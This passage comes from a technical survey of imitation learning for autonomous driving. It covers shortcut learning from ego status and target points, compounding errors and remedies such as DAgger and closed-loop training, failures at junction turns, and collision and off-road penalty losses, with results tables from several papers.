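Driving straight ahead had a lower error than either camera-based planner without ego status. Adding ego status cut UniAD's error by more than half but hardly changed how often it hit a kerb. Ego-MLP had a lower error than the full UniAD but hit kerbs nearly twice as often.

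The dataset explains much of this. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. The shortcut stops helping on more varied driving. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs real traffic in simulation, AD-MLP had the largest displacement error of the baseline planners and completed only 1% of its drives successfully.

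A developer can therefore train a planner without cameras on the same logs and treat its score as the floor. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, report such floors for three current tests:

| Test | Without cameras | Their best camera policy | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 94.5 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 12.7 | 31.4 | 51.3 |
| Rater feedback score | 7.31 | 7.76 | 8.10 |

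The reference is a human driver, except on NAVSIM v2, where it is a planner with perfect information. On Waymo's rater feedback score, a planner that cannot see the road gets 90% of the human score. A result of 7.5 on that test is close to the human score but only slightly above the blind planner's. The gap between the blind planner and the reference is much larger on NAVSIM v2, which also makes the policy plan from positions off the human's path.

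### Steering at target points

Many policies receive their route as target points, coordinates some way ahead on the intended road. In the logs, the expert always drives towards the next point, so steering at it is nearly always correct and much easier than interpreting the camera images. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) showed in *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* that policies learn this shortcut and that it helps them recover from steering errors, because steering at the point brings a drifting car back to its route.

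The pull toward the point becomes dangerous when the straight line to it is unsafe to drive. Nguyen and colleagues saw their starting policy, TransFuser++, steer sharply toward points in the next lane regardless of traffic there, and toward points inside obstacles. When a point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, planning failed completely. These failures occurred even in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility cannot explain them.

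Nguyen and colleagues attribute the bias to two design faults. A single point does not say enough about the route, for example whether a lane change comes first. The network also received the point very late, in a small final component that had little capacity to weigh it against the scene. They corrected these faults one at a time, after first changing the expert that produced the training data. These are the average driving scores of three training runs in CARLA:

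| Version | Longest6 v2 (2 km routes) | Bench2Drive (150 m routes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the policy can sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Changing the expert brought the largest gain on long routes. The original expert was a program that knew the exact position and speed of every road user, so it sometimes braked for people the policy could not see. The camera images don't show the reason for such braking, so a network can fit it only by using something that happens to accompany it. The new expert, LEAD, drives about as well as the old one, but it ignores road users outside the policy's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction.

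Moving the target point earlier helped mainly by preventing failed plans. The third point made little difference on the long routes, where the 1.4-point gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. It improved results more clearly on the short routes.

With the weaker pull, policies left their route more often because they no longer snapped back to the target point after a mistake. A team that removes a shortcut may therefore have to teach the policy another way to recover. It is also unclear how far the change of expert would carry over to human recordings, since nobody can stop human drivers from noticing things the cameras miss.

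### Withholding the cue during training

The simplest remedy is to leave out ego status, the information about the car's own motion. *DriveMLP* reports that Diffusion Planner, which learns from logs, scored nearly 10 points lower in closed loop when it received more of this information. *DriveMLP*'s own policy, which learns by driving in a simulator, did better with it. A policy that only copies its current speed in the simulator soon drifts from the human's path and loses reward, so training corrects this. Ego status is useful in principle, and whether it does harm depends on how the policy learns to use it.

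Input dropout is a compromise that hides the cue in a random share of the training samples, as Bansal and colleagues did with past motion in ChauffeurNet, so the policy has to manage without it in those samples. If the cue is rarely hidden, the policy can still get most of its loss reduction from copying.

Adversarial training keeps the input but tries to remove the part that invites copying. A second network, the adversary, tries to work out the driver's previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the policy's internal features $z$. The policy then minimises

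$$\ell\big(\pi(z),a_t\big)-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(z,a_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Features that reveal the previous action make the adversary's error small and so raise the policy's loss. The difficulty is that a driver who was braking a moment ago should usually be braking now, so hiding the previous action completely would also hide much of the right answer. One way round this is to tell the adversary the current action $a_t$ and penalise only what the features add to it. The method still needs a second network and a well-chosen $\lambda$, which makes it harder to run than dropout.

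De Haan and colleagues proposed testing which inputs cause the expert's actions. According to Spencer and colleagues, this requires further help from the expert during training, which is hard to arrange with human drivers.

### KE:SAI's three training stages

The recipe that KE:SAI published in November 2026 controls when each cue becomes available. Its policy can use the front camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed, and target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. Training has three stages, each of which starts from the network produced by the one before:

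1. In pretraining, the network learns perception only. It marks out the road and other objects on a top-down map, and has neither the speed nor the target points.
2. In midtraining, KE:SAI attaches a planner that receives the speed. There are still no target points, so at a fork the planner has to choose a branch from the scene alone.
3. In posttraining, the planner receives the target points and learns to follow a route. The perception part of the network stays fixed, so this stage cannot wear away what it has learned.

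The order matters because training tends to find the easiest way of reducing the loss first. If a network has to learn to see and plan at the same time, copying the speed is far easier than recognising a slowing car. After pretraining, the planner already has information about that car and needs much less additional learning to react to it. Copying would still reduce the loss, so training in stages makes the shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

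During posttraining, KE:SAI drops each target point with a probability of 91%. The chance that all three are missing is

$$0.91^3\approx 0.75,$$

so in three quarters of the samples the planner has to drive from its other inputs. Another 22% have exactly one point, and about 2% have two or three. A more usual dropout rate of 50% would leave only 12.5% of samples without any point, and the planner could get most of its loss reduction by following the points.

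Leaving out the target points makes forks ambiguous, because the input no longer shows which branch to take. KE:SAI's staged training therefore depends on its flow-matching loss, which does not average the branches as squared error does. A team that adopted the stages but kept squared error could make its policy worse.

The earlier camera image addresses late braking by showing whether the gap to the car ahead is closing. With only one image, the planner has to infer the other car's motion from its own speed, since a car following at 10 m/s is usually behind another travelling at 10 m/s. But the two images also show how the ego vehicle has been moving, and comparing that with its current speed indicates whether it has been braking. The second image could therefore reinforce the copying habit in a network that had not already learned to use the scene.

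KE:SAI found that training in the three stages worked better than supplying the target points to the planner from the start, using the same amount of computing power. It counts the stages, the dropout, the earlier image and the flow-matching loss as the four central elements of the recipe. The policy's lead over Alpamayo in AlpaSim is weaker evidence for any one of them, because the two models also differ in size, data and design. KE:SAI has also released a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, so other teams can see which changes did not help before trying them.

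### Testing a trained policy for shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts by changing one input and leaving the rest alone. Li and colleagues did this with VAD. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, the part of the network that detects objects failed completely, but the plans were almost as accurate as before. When they set the speed input to 100 m/s, the plans became absurd.

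The result with blank images is more convincing than the one with the speed input set to 100 m/s. Any planner should react strongly to that speed, because a car travelling that fast could not stop or turn within a three-second plan. The speed is also far outside the training data, where networks behave unpredictably. A small change in speed is a better test. In the braking scene, stopping within 15 m takes a deceleration of 3.3 m/s² from 10 m/s and 4.8 m/s² from 12 m/s. If the tester raises the speed input from 10 to 12 m/s, a policy that responds to the hazard should plan to brake harder, while one that copies its speed will plan to travel further.

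On a dataset that is three quarters straight driving, blanking the cameras will have little effect on the average error even if the policy uses camera images well in the remaining quarter. The tester should report the change in error separately for frames in which the human braked, turned or set off.

Other shortcuts need their own tests:

- For the inertia problem, place the car at a standstill in front of a green light and a clear road, and measure how long it takes to leave.
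- For target point bias, move a point into the next lane, off the road or into an obstacle, and check whether the plan follows it.
- For blank images, also try real images from a different scene, which look normal to the network but should lead to a different plan.

A policy may also have memorised how to respond to particular objects. Fail2Drive, which Andreas Geiger presented in a September 2026 lecture listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, tests this with 100 paired CARLA routes that include 30 unfamiliar objects and 70 new scenarios. Leading policies, including TransFuser++, ignored some of the new obstacles and made evasive manoeuvres memorised from training.

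## Errors that build up when the policy drives itself

Even a policy that uses no shortcuts makes small errors. When it drives, each error moves the car towards situations that the policy's training data hardly covers, where another error is more likely. Because of this covariate shift, a policy can have a very low loss and still drive off the road within seconds.

### How a 0.1% error rate can ruin a drive

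Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, so a 30-second drive involves $T=300$ decisions. In logged situations, its decisions differ from the human's $\epsilon=0.1\%$ of the time, which gives an average of $T\epsilon=0.3$ mistakes per logged drive.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how much worse the same policy can do when it drives. Until its first mistake, it is still in situations that the human would have reached, so the error rate from the logs applies. The chance that it makes any mistake at all is therefore at most $T\epsilon=0.3$. After that, its training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong, up to 300 of them. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

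$$T\epsilon\times T=T^2\epsilon=300^2\times0.001=90 .$$

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected mistakes on logged situations, to 0.6, but it quadruples the bound, to 360.

A policy reaches the full 90 only if it makes all its errors on the logs at the first decision, for example by getting 30% of starts wrong and never recovering. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the worst case is about 41. Real policies usually do better than both figures because they recover from many small errors.

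Now suppose the policy has the same 0.1% error rate in the situations it reaches by its own driving. It makes $300\times0.001=0.3$ mistakes per drive on average, because this rate already includes any later mistakes that an earlier one leads to. If some mistakes are worse than others, the bound is $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost of the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the worst mistake is a wobble that is easy to correct, with $u=5$, the bound is 1.5. If a mistake can make a crash unavoidable, $u$ can be 300, and the bound is 90 again.

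Training on the situations the policy encounters is therefore most useful for errors that a good driver could still correct. It also doesn't guarantee an error rate of 0.1% in those situations, because they are more varied than the ones the human encounters and may be harder to learn.

### When the worst case applies

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the policy can copy the expert exactly and whether the expert's data covers the situations the policy will reach.

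- In the easy regime, the policy can copy the expert exactly. With enough data, $\epsilon$ falls to zero and there is nothing to build up, so the best remedy is more data and a large enough network.
- In the hard regime, the policy can't copy the expert exactly, and it reaches situations that the expert never visits. Growth with $T^2$ is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert can also label those situations.
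- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the policy still can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. If the policy visits none of them more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the bound for behaviour cloning is the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. With $C=20$ and $u=1$, the 90 falls to 6.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. They show that in this regime a simulator can reduce error growth to linear without new expert labels, by identifying which logged situations the policy will meet more often than the expert did. They also found that popular imitation benchmarks fall in the easy regime, so cloning's good results on them are little evidence of how well it works for driving.

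Spencer and colleagues also use this analysis to disagree with de Haan and colleagues, who blamed causal confusion for policies that copy their own past actions. They reply that the policies in those experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert, so unlimited data covering every situation would have taught them the right behaviour. In their view, a policy with limited data or capacity relies on the previous action because it predicts the expert's next action well, and feedback then turns a few errors into many. They accept that no amount of data would solve the separate problem of an expert responding to something the policy cannot observe. Camera-based driving probably has both problems, since a human driver may brake for something the cameras miss. A simulator can help with the feedback, but only better sensors or a different expert can help with the hidden cause.

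Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a more optimistic result for cloning with log loss, the likelihood loss that includes token cross-entropy. The older bound takes the error rate per decision as given. They ask instead how many recorded drives the policy needs. Longer drives contain more decisions to learn from, so the error rate falls as the drives get longer, which cancels some of the growth. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

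$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ is the largest possible difference in total reward between two drives. If a drive simply passes or fails, $R$ is 1 and length drops out of the formula. If every decision can lose a point, $R$ equals $T$ and growth is linear.

The result requires one of the available policies to match the expert exactly, as in the easy regime. A team can't assume this for a camera-based policy that learns from people, so it still has to measure how errors build up in closed loop.

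### Adding positions that the human never visited

The main remedies differ in which situations the policy trains on and in what counts as the right answer there:

| Remedy | Situations | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted cameras, perturbed starts | Positions near the human's path, chosen by the designer | A path back to the human's |
| DAgger | Those that the policy reaches | What an expert would do there |
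| Reweighting failed scenes | The logs, with some scenes repeated | What the human did |
| Matching whole drives | Those that the policy reaches in simulation | A drive close to the human's, or hard to tell from it |
| Steered rollouts | Those that the policy reaches while the simulator pulls it towards the log | A step towards the log, or the steered drive itself |

Shifting the camera, as in PilotNet's training, is the oldest of these remedies. A real side camera or a simulator can supply the shifted view. ChauffeurNet's synthetic mistakes serve the same purpose. The designer has to choose the shifts, and a policy trained on shifts of half a metre may still fail to recover if it drifts by two metres.

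Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Driver*, measured the effect in simulation with replayed traffic. They trained policies on 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto and counted failures at a fixed scale, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Front collisions | Side collisions | Rear collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 79 | 395 | 997 | 1,618 |
| Cloning with perturbations | 16 | 56 | 411 | 82 |
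| Same, with the car's past motion | 14 | 73 | 678 | 77 |
| Urban Driver, in closed loop | 15 | 46 | 101 | 97 |

Perturbations alone removed 95% of the off-road failures and 80% of the front collisions. Adding the car's past motion as an input then raised rear collisions from 411 to 678, even though that input was withheld part of the time during training, so perturbations did not fix the copying problem described in the previous section.

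### Expert labels on the policy's own situations

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to get linear growth:

1. Train a policy on the logs.
2. Let it drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each one with the right action.
4. Add these samples to all the earlier ones and train again.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

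Each round covers the mistakes made by the previous round's policy. Keeping the old samples stops the new policy from forgetting ordinary driving while it learns to recover.

It is hard to find an expert to provide these labels. As Spencer and colleagues point out, a person would have to give precise steering commands quickly without seeing their effect. A safety driver who takes over during a real test drive can provide some of the labels. In simulation, the expert is usually a program with access to the exact map and the position of every road user. Such a program may react to things that are missing from the policy's input, which is the same problem as with the CARLA expert in the previous section.

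### Repeating the scenes that fail

In *CW-ERM*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the simulator only to decide which logged scenes should get more weight in training. They train an ordinary cloned policy, let it drive through the training scenes in simulation, and list the scenes where it fails. They then train a new policy from scratch with the failed scenes repeated $w$ times, which is equivalent to multiplying their weight in the loss by $w$. If 1% of scenes fail and $w$ is 50, those scenes make up about a third of the new training data.

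The failure test can be anything the simulator can count, including collisions, which have no useful gradient. CARE-Drive uses the same idea, but a NAVSIM score comes from a single plan, whereas Kumar and colleagues use failures that occurred while the policy was driving. They stopped training the first policy early, partly because a fully trained one may fail in too few scenes to produce a useful list of failures.

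With 180 hours of driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto as training data, repeating scenes with front collisions cut front collisions on the test set from 14 to 9, and repeating scenes with side collisions cut side collisions from 55 to 47. The confidence intervals overlap, so these gains are uncertain. Perturbations had made a much larger difference in the same test, cutting front collisions from 67 to 14.

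Reweighting can't add a situation that no human visited, so in theory it suits the Goldilocks regime but not the hard one. Simulator errors also affect the weights. Kumar and colleagues got worse results when they added rear collisions to the events used for reweighting, and they blame false alarms from replayed traffic that can't brake. Repeating scenes too often also did harm. In one series of tests, side collisions fell as $w$ increased to 50, then rose at higher values.

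### Matching the whole drive

Another option is to keep the imitation loss but calculate it on the drive that the policy actually produces. Urban Driver minimises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\|\bar p_t-p_t\|_1\Big],$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the human's position and heading at time $t$, $p_t$ is the policy's after driving there by itself, and $\gamma$ controls how much later moments count. Scheel and colleagues built a simulator simple enough to differentiate, so training can trace an error at the end of a rollout back to the steering command that caused it. They leave the first few steps of each rollout out of the loss, because the car is then still close to where the human put it.

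In a test by Scheel and colleagues, Urban Driver had 260 failures, compared with 567 for cloning with perturbations and without past motion. Almost all of the difference came from rear collisions, and Urban Driver left the road slightly more often. Replayed traffic runs into slow cars, so closed-loop training seems mainly to have taught the car to keep pace. The training also made past motion safe to use as an input. Scheel and colleagues later ran the policy in a real car.

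*DriveMLP* does much the same without a differentiable simulator, by using closeness to the human's position and speed as the reward for reinforcement learning. The same small network, trained in four ways, got these scores on nuPlan:

| Training | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial imitation | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning with safety rewards | 77.2 | 78.1 |
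| Closed-loop reward for staying near the log | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The 54-point gain over cloning in reactive traffic overstates what a team should expect, because the cloned network had no perturbed data to learn from and received the speed and acceleration inputs that encourage copying. When the same training replaced the original method in three stronger planners, their scores rose by only 1.3, 5.3 and 3.3 points. The policy also learns about collisions directly, not just through imitation, because hitting something or leaving the road ends the drive with a fixed penalty.

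Both methods still use the human's position at each moment as the target, so they still penalise a driver who sensibly waits behind a cyclist. They also require other road users to repeat their recorded movements during training. If the traffic reacted, the human's path might no longer be a sensible response.

Adversarial imitation removes the timed target. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell the policy's driving from human driving, while the policy learns to fool it:

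$$\min_\pi\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

The policy does well if, over whole drives, it produces each combination of situation and action about as often as people do. It therefore isn't penalized for passing a parked car two seconds later than the recorded driver, as long as people sometimes drive that way.

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) tested this on recordings of a Los Angeles motorway. Cloned policies began close to the human's path but drifted further from it over the simulation, as the theory predicts. Adversarially trained policies stayed closer and, unlike the cloned ones, kept to the road for long stretches. They also braked hard less often than people do.

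However, training two networks against each other is hard to keep stable. *DriveMLP* found adversarial imitation the most difficult method to scale to nuPlan, even with added stabilising techniques. On a simple motorway simulator, adversarial imitation took three times as many training steps as training with a reward for staying near the log.

### Steering rollouts back towards the log

When a rollout strays far from the log, the log no longer provides a sensible training target. Two related methods prevent this by modifying the rollout.

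*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAT-K, a method for policies that choose from a list of small movements. At each step, CAT-K looks at the $K$ movements to which the policy assigns the highest probability and carries out the one that ends closest to the logged position. If the three most likely movements would leave the car 0.2 m, 0.6 m and 1.1 m from the log, the car makes the first. The policy therefore visits situations produced by its own choices but seldom gets far from the human's path. The training target at each step is the movement that leads back towards the log.

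*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to policies that produce whole plans from camera images. It also guides the rollout towards the human's path, but uses the guided rollout as a new demonstration. This avoids calculating a separate recovery action for every situation.

Choosing $K$ is a compromise between too much guidance and too little. When $K$ is very large, the car can nearly always choose a movement that follows the log, so the rollout adds little to ordinary cloning. With $K=1$, the policy drives unaided and can drift into situations where the log no longer helps.

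### Making the policy damp its own errors

Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, leave the training data alone and change the loss. For each logged situation, they calculate how a small deviation would develop if the policy kept control, and add a penalty if it would grow:

$$\ell+\lambda\sum_i\max\big(0,\operatorname{Re}\sigma_i\big).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are growth rates, $\operatorname{Re}$ takes their real part, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After four seconds, a 10 cm error grows to 74 cm at a rate of 0.5 per second and shrinks to 1.4 cm at a rate of −0.5 per second.

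The calculation requires a model of how the car and its surroundings respond to the policy. Without a model of the surroundings, the penalty covers only the car's own motion and relies on the rest of the scene staying similar to the training data. The method's main physical test was a robot arm playing air hockey, so its value for driving in traffic is uncertain.

*Sequence of Expert* (Li and colleagues) reduces the build-up of errors without changing the training. Li and colleagues found that planners trained with different random seeds had nearly the same loss but performed substantially differently in closed loop and failed in different scenes. Letting two of them take turns, ideally at every other step, improved every planner they tested on nuPlan. When one network handles a situation badly, the other may handle it better and bring the car back before the error grows.

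### Why leading models fail ordinary turns

A right-angle turn at a junction is a simple test of these ideas, because the car has to keep correcting its heading while the view changes quickly. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 such turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, a simulator for longer drives based on nuPlan's recordings. They tested six released models and a policy of their own. A turn failed if the car left the road, caused a collision, stalled, missed the turn or never reached the junction. Running a red light did not count as a failure.

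| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' policy | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

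The six released models passed 36% of turns on average. The four that have NAVSIM scores produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of turns on that benchmark, under a stricter rule. Turning is easy on NAVSIM because the car is already turning in about half of the turn samples, so the policy only has to continue.

The human row is a replay that can't react to traffic, so its failures on HUGSIM are collisions with vehicles the simulator added. Other vehicles were a minor problem for the models, since at-fault collisions accounted for only about a tenth of their failures. Most of the models weren't simply bad at driving in these simulators, either. On Odyssey, the four that turned best passed 87% to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road.

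To find out where the turns went wrong, Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starting positions. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns. How the car approached the junction rarely explained the difference. The models had corrected the changes in heading and speed by 10 m before the junction, and many runs that looked almost identical to successful ones at that point still failed. Inside the junction, the failing car's heading drifted and the policy corrected it too little.

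They confirmed this by changing the car's position or heading at the junction entry on turns that a model normally passed. These are the numbers of turns that then failed:

| Change at the entry | garage | Gao and colleagues' policy | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Rotate 2° towards the inside | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotate 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
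| Rotate 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

An uncorrected heading error of 4° takes a car 0.7 m off its line after 10 m, which can be enough to hit a kerb. Each model was vulnerable on only one side, so the cause may differ among the three.

In the reverse experiment, Gao and colleagues rotated each plan by the car's heading error relative to the human's path, typically less than 2°, before passing it to the controller. This fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed only three. A car on the road has no human path to compare itself with, so the correction is useful only for diagnosis.

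These results partly fit the theory of compounding errors. Inside AlpaSim junctions, garage's plans went outside a 1 m corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. But in failed turns, the first bad plan typically came when the car was only 0.2 to 0.5 m from the human's path, closer than the cars usually were in successful turns. A large position error is therefore a poor warning sign for this kind of failure.

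Some missed turns have a different cause. WA-JEPA often drove straight because it ignored the command to turn. In 78% of the turns it trained on, the car's past motion already showed that a turn had begun, so the model could learn to plan turns without using the command.

### Which training fixed the turns

Gao and colleagues' own policy began as the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which was not designed to turn at junctions. They kept its image-processing layers fixed and trained only 5% of its parameters. Before this training, it passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on human logs, including views from shifted positions, raised this to 51%. DAgger in AlpaSim, with a map-based program as the expert, raised it to 76%. More than half of the gain therefore came from human logs, before the policy had trained on any of its own driving.

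The policy also improved in simulators it had not trained in, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. To isolate the effect of DAgger's labels, Gao and colleagues repeated the final training without the samples the program had labelled, and the pass rate fell by 9, 14 and 15 points on the three benchmarks.

The policy's remaining failures involved heading errors at junctions, so Gao and colleagues pushed the simulated car off its line there and trained the policy on the recoveries. This helped only after an artificial push, when the new version completed 23 of 27 turns without incident, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long without the new data. On turns without a push, the new version did no better in any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 points fewer than the comparison version.

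Recovery training had taught the policy to recover by following the route line in its input, a shortcut much like steering at target points. When the testers moved that line 1.75 m sideways, the policy's plan moved by 38% of the shift, about twice as much as the comparison version's. Odyssey's route line often lies outside the correct lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy drove cleanly, the recovery-trained version drove only two cleanly, but it drove 11 cleanly when the testers supplied an accurate line.

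Making the route line unreliable during training reduced this dependence, and two versions trained this way had pass rates on Odyssey turns 8 and 9 points higher than the policies they started from. But training one of the original policies for as many extra steps, without new data, produced most of the same gain. A team testing extra recovery data should therefore also train a version for equally long without it.

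### What the log can still teach away from the human's path

Once the car has left the human's trajectory, much of the log no longer applies. Suppose both travel at 10 m/s, and the car reaches a junction two seconds before the human did. It is then 20 m ahead of the human's logged position, and the human's position one second later is still 10 m behind it. Following that target would mean reversing. The replayed traffic is also two seconds earlier than the traffic the human met at the junction.

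*Lao Siji* tests which parts of the log are still useful. It comes from the same group as LaWanle and describes what appears to be the same policy, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The group tested the policy on 433 AlpaSim scenes, each scored from 0 to 1. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m from the route.

For situations the policy reaches by itself, the map program draws a path back to the centre of the lane, shifted by up to half a metre to match the human's position in the lane. The program takes little else from the log. It may also use the human's speed when the policy is falling behind for no reason, but it never slows the policy down.

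Using more of the logged human driving in training did not help. Directly imitating the human's drives through the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Using the human's path or speed as the target in situations the policy reached by its own driving made no clear difference to the score, but it led to more collisions and departures from the road. A longer period of imitation before the closed-loop training also increased these failures. That version had the lowest displacement error of its group and the largest increase in these failures.

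The log's path is still useful close to where it was recorded. The final training also included logged frames seen from up to a metre to the side or a few degrees off, with the human's path as the target. Leaving out these frames lowered the score by 0.063, compared with 0.117 for leaving out the program's corrections. This may also explain why Urban Driver and *DriveMLP* can use the human's timed positions successfully. Urban Driver's loss keeps pulling the car back to the log, and *DriveMLP* ends any drive that strays too far from it.

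Closed-loop training reduced only the kind of error that its targets addressed. After training on logs alone, the policy scored zero in 56 scenes because it left the road or the route, and in 15 because it hit something in front. After the closed-loop rounds, the first number fell to 16 and the second stayed at 15. A separate speed rule, based on openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead, prevented most front collisions, which rose to 76 without it. In most of the remaining front collisions, the policy had arrived earlier than the human, typically by two seconds. *Lao Siji* did not test whether the policy could have learned to brake from targets that told it to slow down.

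## Adding penalties for bad driving to the imitation loss

The methods in the previous section mostly change the situations a policy trains on. A designer can also change what the loss measures, by adding terms for outcomes that the car should avoid:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imit}}+w_{\text{col}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{col}}+w_{\text{road}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{road}}+w_{\text{route}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{route}} .$$

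The first term can be any of the imitation losses from earlier sections. The other terms penalize collisions, leaving the road and straying from the route, and each weight $w$ sets how much its term counts.

### Penalties with a usable gradient

Training improves a policy by calculating how the loss would change if the plan moved slightly. A yes-or-no collision check is useless for this because moving a plan by a centimetre almost never changes the result, so the penalty has to change gradually as the plan gets better or worse.

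One solution is to measure overlap on a top-down grid. For each cell, the policy predicts the probability $B_k(x,y)$ that the ego vehicle will cover it at step $k$, and the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{col}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y),$$

where $O_k$ is 1 in cells that another road user occupies and 0 elsewhere, and the grid has $W\times H$ cells. If the policy gives a cyclist's cell a probability of 30%, lowering it to 20% reduces the loss, so training pushes the predicted car out of occupied cells. For leaving the road, $O_k$ marks the off-road cells instead.

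The other common form is a distance margin, $\max(0,\delta-d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest hazard. With $\delta=1$ m, a waypoint 0.7 m from the road edge has a penalty of 0.3, which falls to zero as the waypoint moves 0.3 m further from the edge. The penalty applies before the car touches anything, but it also penalises a human driver who squeezes safely past a parked van.

Small differences in how a penalty is defined determine whether it provides a gradient. *DRIFT* uses a graded penalty for waypoints close to the road edge but a constant one for waypoints outside it. A constant penalty provides no gradient, so only the imitation loss pulls those waypoints back. *SilentWAM* (2026) bases its penalty on how far outside the road the car is, so the penalty itself pulls the car back.

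### ChauffeurNet's losses

Many later designs are modeled on Waymo's ChauffeurNet (2018), which plans ten waypoints 0.2 seconds apart. Its imitation loss uses cross-entropy for the grid cell of each waypoint and for the cells the car covers. It uses absolute error for heading, speed and the exact position within the cell.

Bansal and colleagues added overlap penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They also added a geometry loss, which draws the human's path as a strip as wide as the car and penalises any part of the predicted car outside it:

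$$\mathcal L_{\text{geom}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,\big(1-G(x,y)\big),$$

where $G$ is 1 inside the strip. The strip has no timing, so unlike displacement error, this term charges nothing for following the same path more slowly.

### Why penalties need bad situations

The recorded drivers never collided with anything. Once a policy has learned to plan close to their paths, its predicted car rarely overlaps another vehicle, so the collision penalty and its gradient are close to zero. Bansal and colleagues expected the penalty to help only in the first rounds of training on clean logs. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) explains that the company did not want its drivers to climb kerbs or nearly collide just to record how to recover.

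Bansal and colleagues therefore created bad situations artificially. They took a logged path, kept its two ends fixed, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth curve through the new point. They discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept those that hit other vehicles or left the road, so that the policy could learn from the penalties. They weighted each altered example a tenth as much as a real one so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

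The imitation loss trains the policy to follow the new curve, even when that curve runs through a parked car. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of weakening this loss. One halved its weight in all examples. The other, imitation dropout, removed it from a random half of the examples. For all versions of the policy, they also hid the car's past motion in half of the examples, to discourage copying.

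### What each ingredient changed

Bansal and colleagues tested five versions in closed loop, with 20 simulated runs for each type of scenario. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well. The differences appeared in three harder scenarios:

| Training | Parked car: passes | Parked car: hits it | Parked car: gets stuck | Recovers from a bad position on a curve | Slows for a slow car |
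|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 75% |
| With altered paths | 55% | 45% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| With altered paths and penalties | 40% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Same, with half the imitation weight | 55% | 45% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
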